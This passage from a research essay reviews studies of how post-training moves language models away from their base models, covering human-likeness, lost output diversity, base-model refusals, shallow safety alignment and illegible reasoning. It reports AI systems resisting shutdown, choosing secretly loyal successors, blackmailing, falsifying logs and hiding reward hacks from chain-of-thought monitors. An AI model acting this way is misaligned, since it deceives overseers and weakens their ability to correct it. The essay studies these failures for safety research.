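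The gap was largest on language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people rely on. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the gap. Merely putting more probability on the most common human response wouldn't have changed how often the models picked it, but post-trained models picked it less often.

Moving away from the base model can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, on tasks it hadn't seen. It matched people better than its base model did by 0.28 standard deviations, whereas ordinary post-training made models match people less well, by a smaller amount. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned models on real survey results and cut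 the gap between the models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46%. These models became more human-like because of what they were trained on, and you couldn't tell that from the size of the change alone.

The advantage of base models also depends on the situation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted human decisions in games. For each pair, they checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices, leaving out pairs that gave unreliable answers. The table shows how many pairs favored each type of model.

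| Decisions | Base model closer to people | Post-trained model closer |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even in bargaining, the post-trained models predicted people's decisions better in the first round, by 61 pairs to 32. From the second round on, the base models predicted them better, by 82 pairs to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that this is because post-training teaches a model what people approve of. This helps to predict a single decision, where people often act much as a textbook recommends. Over several rounds, people start to bluff, hold grudges and retaliate, and a model trained towards approved behaviour underestimates how often they do.

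The prompt format doesn't explain the result, since base models still won about five to one when both versions received the same prompt. The human players in the repeated games were playing against language models, mostly without being told, so they may have been reacting to unusual opponents. The test also measures how well a model predicts other people's moves, so a model that underestimates how often people retaliate could be pleasant to play against, or it could just be bad at predicting what people do.

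### Where people disagree

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of human data, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys, and tested 45 models. A score of 100 means a model matched the spread of human answers exactly, and 0 means it did no better than giving every option equal probability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9.

The effect of post-training depended almost entirely on how much people disagreed. On questions where people nearly all agreed, instruct models scored up to 40 points higher than their base models. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94), and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. The advantage disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means people chose every option equally often. For a yes-or-no question, that is roughly a 76–24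 split.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. They estimate that instruct models gain 6.5 points by following the instructions better and lose 1.7 by giving less varied answers. However, they measured the two kinds of model differently, reading the base models' answers from token probabilities but asking the instruct models to state percentages. An instruct model may be good at describing how a group of people would answer without being able to behave like them.

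*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately, using 59 questions about economic opinions from a US survey by the Pew Research Center. In one test, each model answered many times as an individual respondent, and a judge model sorted its free-text answers into the survey's options. In the other, the model estimated what percentage of people chose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real survey results, so lower is better.

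| Model | Answering as respondents | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

All three base models were better respondents, and the two larger post-trained models were better at estimating. The base models were still not very good respondents. Assuming that every option is equally popular gives an average distance of 0.271, and the base models beat that baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They did better on a measure that gives partial credit for answers close to the right one on the survey's scale.

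Base and post-trained models also erred in opposite directions when asked to answer as members of a group, such as Democrats or Protestants. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may be playing an assistant that is playing a Democrat, which would fit the persona selection model. They add that post-training might instead just make outputs less varied.

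Models also reproduced the spread of a group's survey answers far better than they predicted any individual's answers, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). Binz and colleagues found that telling base or instruct models a participant's age, nationality, education and other details made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's responses. Neither result shows that a base model has a person's dispositions, because a model can reproduce a group's range of answers without having a stable character of its own.

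### Random numbers and poems

When people try to be random, they pick 7 too often and avoid repeating themselves. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same habits in post-trained models. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models slightly favoured 7, but the post-trained versions chose it far more often, and Meta's own post-trained version chose it most of the time.

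When West and Potts asked models for ten random numbers in a row, the post-trained models most often gave ten different ones. A random sequence has no repeats only about once in 650 tries. It typically has three, as the base models' sequences did. The base models were therefore better at the task, but the post-trained models behaved more like people, who also tend to avoid repeats. The evidence about people comes from earlier psychology research, since West and Potts didn't test people on these prompts.

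In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit predictable play. West and Potts set each model against a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. Per hundred games, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's post-trained version lost 50 more than it won. The post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which West and Potts compare to human overconfidence.

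People then judged four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The test was small, with only five poems per model on each subject, but it shows how training on preferences could make writing both more popular and more predictable.

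Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, examined how the loss of randomness grows. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 tries, but it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the same distribution.

In three model families, the instruct version was worse than its base at this kind of task. In OLMo 2, the average total variation distance from the target rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimization and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues also created models partway between a base model and its post-trained version:

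θ(α) = θ(base) + α [ θ(trained) − θ(base) ].

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the trained model, and α = 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. For Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20 at α = 0, 0.46 at α = 1 and 0.52 at α = 1.25. Along this one line, distance from the base model predicts the loss of randomness well.

Moving away from the base model doesn't always increase error. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, largely code, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than the original base model's 0.20. The extra training presumably moved its weights a long way, though Jang and colleagues don't report how far.

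### Variety lost in post-training

Losing variety in the meaning of a model's replies matters more than losing randomness. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this variety across the three lines of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They drew 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and used another model to measure how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows how much each training stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the base model's.

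| Line of post-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Conversation | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Preference training can narrow a model because the optimal policy under a weak KL penalty turns raters' slight preference for one opinion into near-unanimity. But that can't be the main cause in the reasoning line, which lost most of its variety before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data, because two other models wrote all the examples for the line's supervised fine-tuning. The conversation line started from that narrowed model and regained some variety when it trained on examples from more sources. Making the reasoning models answer without reasoning first didn't bring the variety back.

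Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

The trade-off is clearer with stories, where no answer is wrong. A judge model preferred the stories of the fully trained reasoning and conversation models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the trained models amounted to only 2.6 distinct ones, compared with about 6.9 for 16 from the base model. The trained models' stories were more alike but used a more varied vocabulary, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the models had lost variety. The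 RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

The reasoning line lost even more variety, 78%, on a set of questions about contested values. This is closer to a loss of norms than repetitive stories are. An assistant that gives millions of people the same side of a moral disagreement could do harm even when each answer is thoughtful and polite.

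### When being less human is an improvement

Human behaviour varies because people disagree and make mistakes, but also because some lie, cheat and bully. A model that loses any of this variation looks less human on the tests above. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models, all post-trained, often predicted people's answers to questionnaires on Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) and belief in conspiracy theories less accurately than if they had treated every answer as equally likely. West and Potts suggest that even the loss of unpredictability in games could be good for safety, since people often use unpredictability to compete with or deceive each other.

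None of this shows that the post-trained models behave more kindly. A model can underestimate how often people manipulate each other and still manipulate its own users. A base model may also predict retaliation well without being prone to retaliate itself. To find out whether a model has lost its norms, researchers have to put it in a situation where it can lie or retaliate and see what it does.

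Distance from average human behaviour can't settle the question. In the town with the lost wallets, a model that always returns them and a model that always keeps them each have a reverse KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the residents' behaviour. A model that always gives the same one of three equally popular political opinions has a larger divergence from the public, at 1.10 nats.

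## Are base models safe, and what does safety training change?

Base models aren't reliably safe. They often help with harmful requests, although most refuse some of the time even without safety training. How often they refuse depends on their training data and on the character they are prompted to play. Safety training makes refusals much more common by moving the model away from its base, so on harmful requests a larger divergence can mean the model is safer.

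Limiting how far a model can move from its base model preserves whatever the base model does. To judge the anchor claim, we therefore need to know how base models behave when someone asks them for help with a crime or gives them the role of an AI with real responsibilities.

### How base models respond to harmful requests

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and post-trained versions of two models and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, and the chat version never did. For Gemma 7B, the rate was 85.4% for the base version and 2.1% for the post-trained version.

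A newer base model did better on a different test. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of Olmo 3 7B a dialogue with each request as the user's line and let it write the assistant's line. It refused 56.3% of 200 unsafe requests and only 5.5% of 250 safe ones with similar wording. It gave harmful replies to 27.3% of the unsafe requests, and the remaining replies neither refused nor did obvious harm. It refused all eight times it was asked how to commit a massacre, and once it also apologised and offered to help with something else, much as a finished assistant would.

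*Base LLMs refuse too* reports similar behaviour in three older base models, which refused 48% of harmful requests on average, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just refusing at random.

Base models also seem to recognise harmful requests much as chat models do. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified a direction in chat models' activations that controls refusal. The corresponding base models' activations lined up with this direction on harmful instructions but not on harmless ones. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, adding the direction to base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. For two of the three models, safety training appeared to strengthen a mechanism that was already there.

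Some of these refusals may come from ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data, but probably not all. LLaMA 1 7B was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and safety training seemed to change its internal mechanisms more than those of the newer models. In the comments, the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, whose training data also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand.

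One reader wasn't surprised, since assistants in human writing refuse instructions, especially harmful ones. Another added that a base model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples.

Developers can also deliberately add refusals to the pretraining data. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, turned harmful web text into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding safety reflections to the pretraining text. Attacks on the resulting base model succeeded 2.92% of the time, or 1.01% with a variant of the method, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary base model. Staying close to the base model therefore gives more assurance of safety with some base models than with others.

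Post-training doesn't guarantee refusals either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful prompts. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but one developer's assistant can evidently refuse harmful requests less often than another developer's base model.

### The alignment prior

An AI that refuses every dangerous request might still lie to its developers or resist being switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) study such behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. They define a base model's alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that the model draws from when a prompt asks it to act as a particular character.

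This fits the earlier picture of a base model as a mixture of characters. Suppose that a model cast as an AI assistant gives 80% of the weight to a loyal helper, who resists shutdown 5% of the time, and 20% to a film villain, who resists it 95% of the time. Its prior probability of resisting shutdown is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%.

To find out where the prior comes from, Tice and colleagues pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

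They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
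|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the drop from 40% to 6% suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. The documents about misaligned AIs had a much weaker effect, which didn't extend to the textbook questions.

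A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect a lack of consistent preference more than a tendency towards misconduct. Still, a model that chooses the misaligned action almost half the time is a poor baseline for safe behaviour.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference comparisons. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with extra documents about aligned AIs. This gap was smaller than it had been before post-training.

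The same post-training made the ordinary model behave better but generally made the best model behave slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples, which were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests rather than about deception or power-seeking.

Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better after post-training than the model trained without them. The extra examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A base model's score on these questions is therefore an imperfect guide even to the behaviour of the assistant that developers will make from it.

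The prior is also fairly easy to change. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. Models trained on these examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on ability tests. Rewriting public-domain novels to include kindly AI companions did little to improve alignment scores, and the synthetic examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

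These results all come from small models answering questions with two options. Training each version took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs. They also didn't try reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which was common at leading companies by then.

### Does the prior survive reasoning training?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post by Tomek Korbak and others, fills part of that gap. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs and another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, while the third skipped this stage. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. None of them received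 safety training, which would have made the effect of the documents harder to see.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study and all three scored much better. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in seven chat tests, whose subjects included deception, blackmail, sabotage of human oversight and compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad examples scored about the same on five of the tests. The version trained on good examples did better on blackmail but worse on concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more salient, however the AIs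 in them behaved.

In the third group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave them chances to break rules secretly, and others gave them coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three versions didn't differ significantly. The version trained on good examples was the best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but the worst on a task that involved checking long documents.

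More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did. As it continued, scores improved on every chat test except blackmail. This counts against the claim that divergence from the base model indicates risk, since longer training normally takes a model further from its base, and here behaviour mostly improved. It also counts against the simplest version of Byrnes's worry, that rewarding results steadily wears away the decency a model learned from people.

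The evidence is weaker than a direct test would be, because the post gives no KL divergences. We therefore can't say how far each version moved or whether the ones that moved furthest behaved best. Scores on Tice and colleagues' questions stayed flat or fell slightly in two of the three versions, and rose and then fell in the third. A model might also score better because it has become better at working out what a test measures. OpenAI says future studies of these documents should control for awareness of testing, which could also affect the comparison between earlier and later stages of reinforcement learning. Blackmail is an awkward exception, because the model in that test faces replacement, which gives it a strong incentive to misbehave.

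The researchers describe their findings as early negative results. They tried only one kind of document, and say that 340 million tokens may have been too few or that the documents might work better earlier in pretraining. The effects of this intervention didn't carry over to realistic tasks, but those of a different one might.

### Safety training as distance

Training a model to refuse harmful requests necessarily moves it away from a base model that often complies. The earlier inequality for bad events gives the minimum. Cutting Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to zero requires an average reverse KL of at least

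log(1 / 0.314) ≈ 1.16 nats

on those requests, because the base model gave harmless replies only 31.4% of the time. For Gemma 7B, going from 85.4% to 2.1% requires at least 1.8 nats. The real distances are probably larger, since post-training also changes style and format.

Measuring divergence on the most relevant prompts doesn't solve the problem. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) presents a method for training a reasoning model to think through whether a request is safe, and compares the trained model with the starting model at each token. The KL divergence was high throughout the replies to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. Safety training would therefore have set off an alarm that measured divergence on safety prompts.

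A damaged assistant could show the same pattern, so developers also have to look at what the model now does on those requests.

### Why the first few tokens change most

In many models, safety training changes little beyond the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and compared the base and chat models' predictions at each token. The KL divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on, where the predictions were very similar. Chat models normally refuse in those first few tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its own replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

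Changing the opening of a reply is often enough to prevent a harmful one, because a base model will usually continue a refusal once it has started. Qi and colleagues began base models' replies with a short refusal, without changing the models' weights. Depending on the phrase, the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

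A crude opening can also make a model refuse too much. In Wang and colleagues' tests, starting with an apology made the base version of Olmo 3 refuse 99% of unsafe requests, but also 89% of safe ones. An opening typical of the step-by-step reasoning in its training data worked better. The model then refused 82% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones, and gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time. The same kind of opening made two Qwen base models refuse unsafe requests less often, so the effect depends on what each model learned to associate with those words.

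Wang and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the KL divergence again peaked in the first two tokens. For Olmo 3, training raised the probability of one effective opening from 14% to 65%. Giving the base model that opening raised its score on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the trained model's 75%. This looks a lot like persona selection, with post-training making one of the base model's existing ways of writing much more common.

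Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical reason for the concentration. Suppose that training lowers a harm score, which depends on the whole reply, while a KL penalty keeps the model near its base. Let hₜ be the expected harm after the first t tokens, averaged over the ways the model might finish the reply. The part of the training signal that comes from position t is the average of

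Cov( hₜ, ∇ log π(yₜ | earlier tokens) ),

where Cov is the covariance over the possible choices of the next token yₜ, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing the parameters would make that token more likely. If every available token leaves the expected harm the same, hₜ doesn't vary, and the covariance is zero. Training then has no reason to prefer one token over another at that position.

Young calls the average of (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)² the harm information at position t. It measures how much the token at that position determines whether the reply will be harmful. Suppose half of a model's replies open with a refusal and half with an agreement to help, and the first token fully determines whether the reply is harmful. Expected harm, h, starts at 0.5 and jumps to 0 or 1, so the first position has harm information of 0.25 and every later one has none. If the first token only moved the chance of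 harm to 10% or 90%, the first position would have 0.16, and the later positions would account for the remaining 0.09.

If the training objective puts a small weight λ on harm, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to λ² times the harm information there. The proof assumes that the predictions at each position can be adjusted separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every token. The base model may already behave well late in a reply, so a lack of training signal there doesn't mean the text is harmful.

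After shallow safety training, a model may behave much like its base once a reply gets past its opening without a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that chat models were much more likely to continue a reply harmfully if it had started that way. They also found that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples could undo most of the safety training, and that this fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens.

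To make the training deeper, they added examples in which a reply begins badly and then turns into a refusal, which often made the models more robust. Young proposes a similar fix, an extra penalty at each point in a harmful reply where the model fails to turn back, and concludes that deeper safety training requires more total KL divergence from the base model. For example, suppose the base model has a 1% chance of turning back at some point, and the penalty has a strength of 5. At the optimum, the chance rises to about 60%, which adds 2.1 nats of KL divergence at that point.

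Researchers can miss that extra distance, depending on the text they measure it on. Reverse KL could be almost the same for shallow and deep safety training, because a well-trained model rarely writes the harmful openings it has learned to recover from. Qi and colleagues saw the difference because they measured it on harmful answers.

Some newer systems don't show the shallow pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the user's intent before deciding how to respond. It differed from an unaligned version of the same system throughout the assessment. The difference was largest near the decision and then gradually shrank. Both versions differed sharply from the base model from the first token, because the base model starts answering immediately. Most of their distance from the base model could therefore come from deliberating before answering, which both versions do.

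### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

Safety does correlate with a different distance, the one between how a single model represents safe and harmful requests. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the two groups overlap in a base model and form more separate clusters after safety training. Wider separation was a statistically significant indicator of a model's safety, and models with wider separation were harder to trick into giving harmful replies.

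Preference training makes good replies more likely and bad replies less likely. Haldar and colleagues show that common methods for doing this amount to estimating a divergence between the two sets of replies, with one method corresponding to total variation distance and another to Jensen-Shannon divergence. They explain that to do this well, the model has to distinguish requests that call for a refusal from those that don't, which separates the two groups of requests. The separation was stronger when the training data contrasted compliance with refusal than when it contained ordinary preferences.

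*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses a similar procedure on a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters, measuring separation by the Bhattacharyya distance. If p and q are the distributions of safe and harmful requests in the model's internal space, this is

D = −log ∫ √( p(x) q(x) ) dx.

The measure of separation is zero when the two groups of requests overlap completely. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are m standard deviations apart, it is m²/8, which gives 0.5 at two standard deviations and 2 at four. Every safety-trained version separated the requests more than the base model did. The version trained only on its own replies separated them less than the versions trained partly or entirely on a fixed set of examples.

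By this measure, moving away from the base model is associated with lower risk. The measure is more informative than total distance from the base model because it tracks a distinction the model needs to behave safely. But it covers only harmful requests, so it misses cases like an AI choosing whether its successor will be loyal to its developers, where the request is harmless and the danger is in what the AI decides.

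## Does reinforcement learning pull models away from human ways of thinking?

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less like human writing, especially when the model has to learn something its base model couldn't do. It is much less clear whether reinforcement learning also makes the model's values less human. A model can reason in gibberish and still behave well, and training can make a model's reasoning look more normal while the model cheats more.

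The concern is greatest for reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks only the final answer. This check does not reward the model for reasoning like a human, and developers may run this kind of training for thousands of steps. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning gives the model text to copy, and human raters at least read the replies they rank.

### Training without a KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, builds on group relative policy optimization but drops its KL penalty, a common limit on how far a model moves from its starting point. *DAPO* argues that the limit is unnecessary because reasoning models diverge a long way from that point anyway. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a further penalty for overlong responses.

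DAPO also loosens the clipping that limits each update. With the usual setting, a good token with a probability of 1% is not reinforced further once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to certainty. DAPO raises the first limit to 1.28% so that unlikely tokens can gain more probability and the model keeps exploring. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, the full recipe scored 50% on a competition mathematics test, against 30% for ordinary group relative policy optimization. DAPO attributes that gain to five changes, and dropping the KL penalty isn't one of them, so we can't tell how keeping the penalty would have affected the score.

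*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long reasoning, follows DAPO in removing the penalty. *ProRL* (2025) keeps a penalty but periodically resets the reference model to a recent version of the model being trained, so the penalty doesn't limit the total distance from the base model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a weak penalty (β = 0.001). It barely changed how often the model was right on its first try, but it made the model much less likely to find a correct answer within 128 tries. This is surprising if the penalty is supposed to preserve the range of things a model can write. They tested only one setting, though, and a stronger penalty might have a different effect.

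All of this evidence comes from open research. DAPO's developers complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had left key details out of their reports, and the leading companies still publish little about whether or how they limit divergence. Some large runs have used a penalty on divergence. Mukherjee and colleagues list one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps and still ended up with reasoning that was hard to read.

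### Reasoning that people can't follow

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check it for signs of misconduct, so they lose a safeguard if it becomes unreadable. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. One line reads "Ear illusions." They also cite a 2025 study by Jose, which found that leading reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages made the models considerably worse at their tasks, so the text seems useful to the model even when people can't follow it.

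Sullivan and Koller explain why this can happen. Write z for the reasoning and y for the answer. The probability of an answer is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

summed over every possible chain of reasoning. The reward depends only on the left-hand side, so the model can replace one chain with any other that leads to the same answer. Suppose people solve a problem by two methods equally often, and both always work. A model that uses the first method one time in a million has a forward KL of 6.2 nats from human behaviour. At one time in a trillion, the figure is 13.1 nats. The reward is the same in both cases, and the divergence has no upper limit. Supervised fine-tuning does have a limit, because it keeps training the model to predict the same fixed collection of text.

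The proof shows only how far a model could drift. In practice, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, as *RL's Razor* showed. Sullivan and Koller suggest that this holds when the base model can already do the task. When it can't, the model has to find new behaviour, and may develop strange language as a side effect.

They also prove that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that more capable models will have to be harder to read. I put less weight on this result because it counts accuracy as drift.

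Suppose people get a problem wrong 20% of the time. A model that gets it wrong one time in a million diverges from them by 2.3 nats, and one that gets it wrong one time in a billion diverges by 3.6 nats, even if both models explain every step in plain English. How much readability a model loses for a given gain in accuracy is a separate question, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the proof doesn't answer it.

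Their experiments test the link with new tasks. They trained small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on school mathematics, five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning. Three other models then read part of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed which answer it would reach. A negative summary score means that reinforcement learning left the reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did. Llama scored −0.24, Gemma −0.17 and Qwen 0.02.

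Qwen was also the only model that could already do the task before training. Its base model reached the right answer in about 61% of attempts, but it often kept going and invented another problem, and it spent much of its training learning to stop. Llama started at about 8% and Gemma at 3%. The pattern fits the explanation, but three models are too few to rule out other differences between the families. The supervised models also learned from worked solutions, which gave them an early advantage in readability.

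Models from other runs of the same training may not be better readers. When Sullivan and Koller used such models in place of the three readers, the Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning still understood each other less well than the supervised ones did. Each run seems to have drifted in a different direction.

Other measurements suggest a smaller effect. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training on correctness alone lowered the model's readability score, as rated by an AI judge, by 2.1 points. The paper's own method scored 94.1 on the same scale. Training the model to write reasoning that really leads to its answer raised the score by about 1.5 points.

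These figures are hard to combine because studies define readability differently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies use an AI judge while others ask people, and that a passage can read smoothly but skip a step that only a stronger model could fill in.

Readable reasoning can also be wrong. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's correct answers to the hardest problems often came from faulty reasoning, which the reward then reinforced. On problems the model could learn, its reasoning improved substantially early in training, so rewarding correct answers can also improve reasoning.

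### When the text and the conduct come apart

A model can reason illegibly without behaving badly. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a review of the reinforcement learning behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reviewers' most notable finding was illegible reasoning during long runs in a few training environments, but they saw little sign of deceptive or highly surprising actions.

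Google accidentally produced the opposite combination. During a small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
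- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

If hacks rose by the same 26% as their visible signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones among them rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

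A KL penalty also affects written reasoning, because it penalises any sentence that is unlikely under the reference model. That could include a frank statement that the model being trained is about to fake a test result. Google's run doesn't test this, but it does give developers a reason to measure divergence in a model's actions separately from divergence in its written reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can become less useful for monitoring even if it stays readable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. Base models that predict text better are also better at solving problems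 without written reasoning, so a model can become harder to monitor because its base model improved, even if the model diverges no further from that base. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

Developers can also miss such a change when it happens. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew at its release because the test for this didn't exist yet.

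### From cheating to wider misconduct

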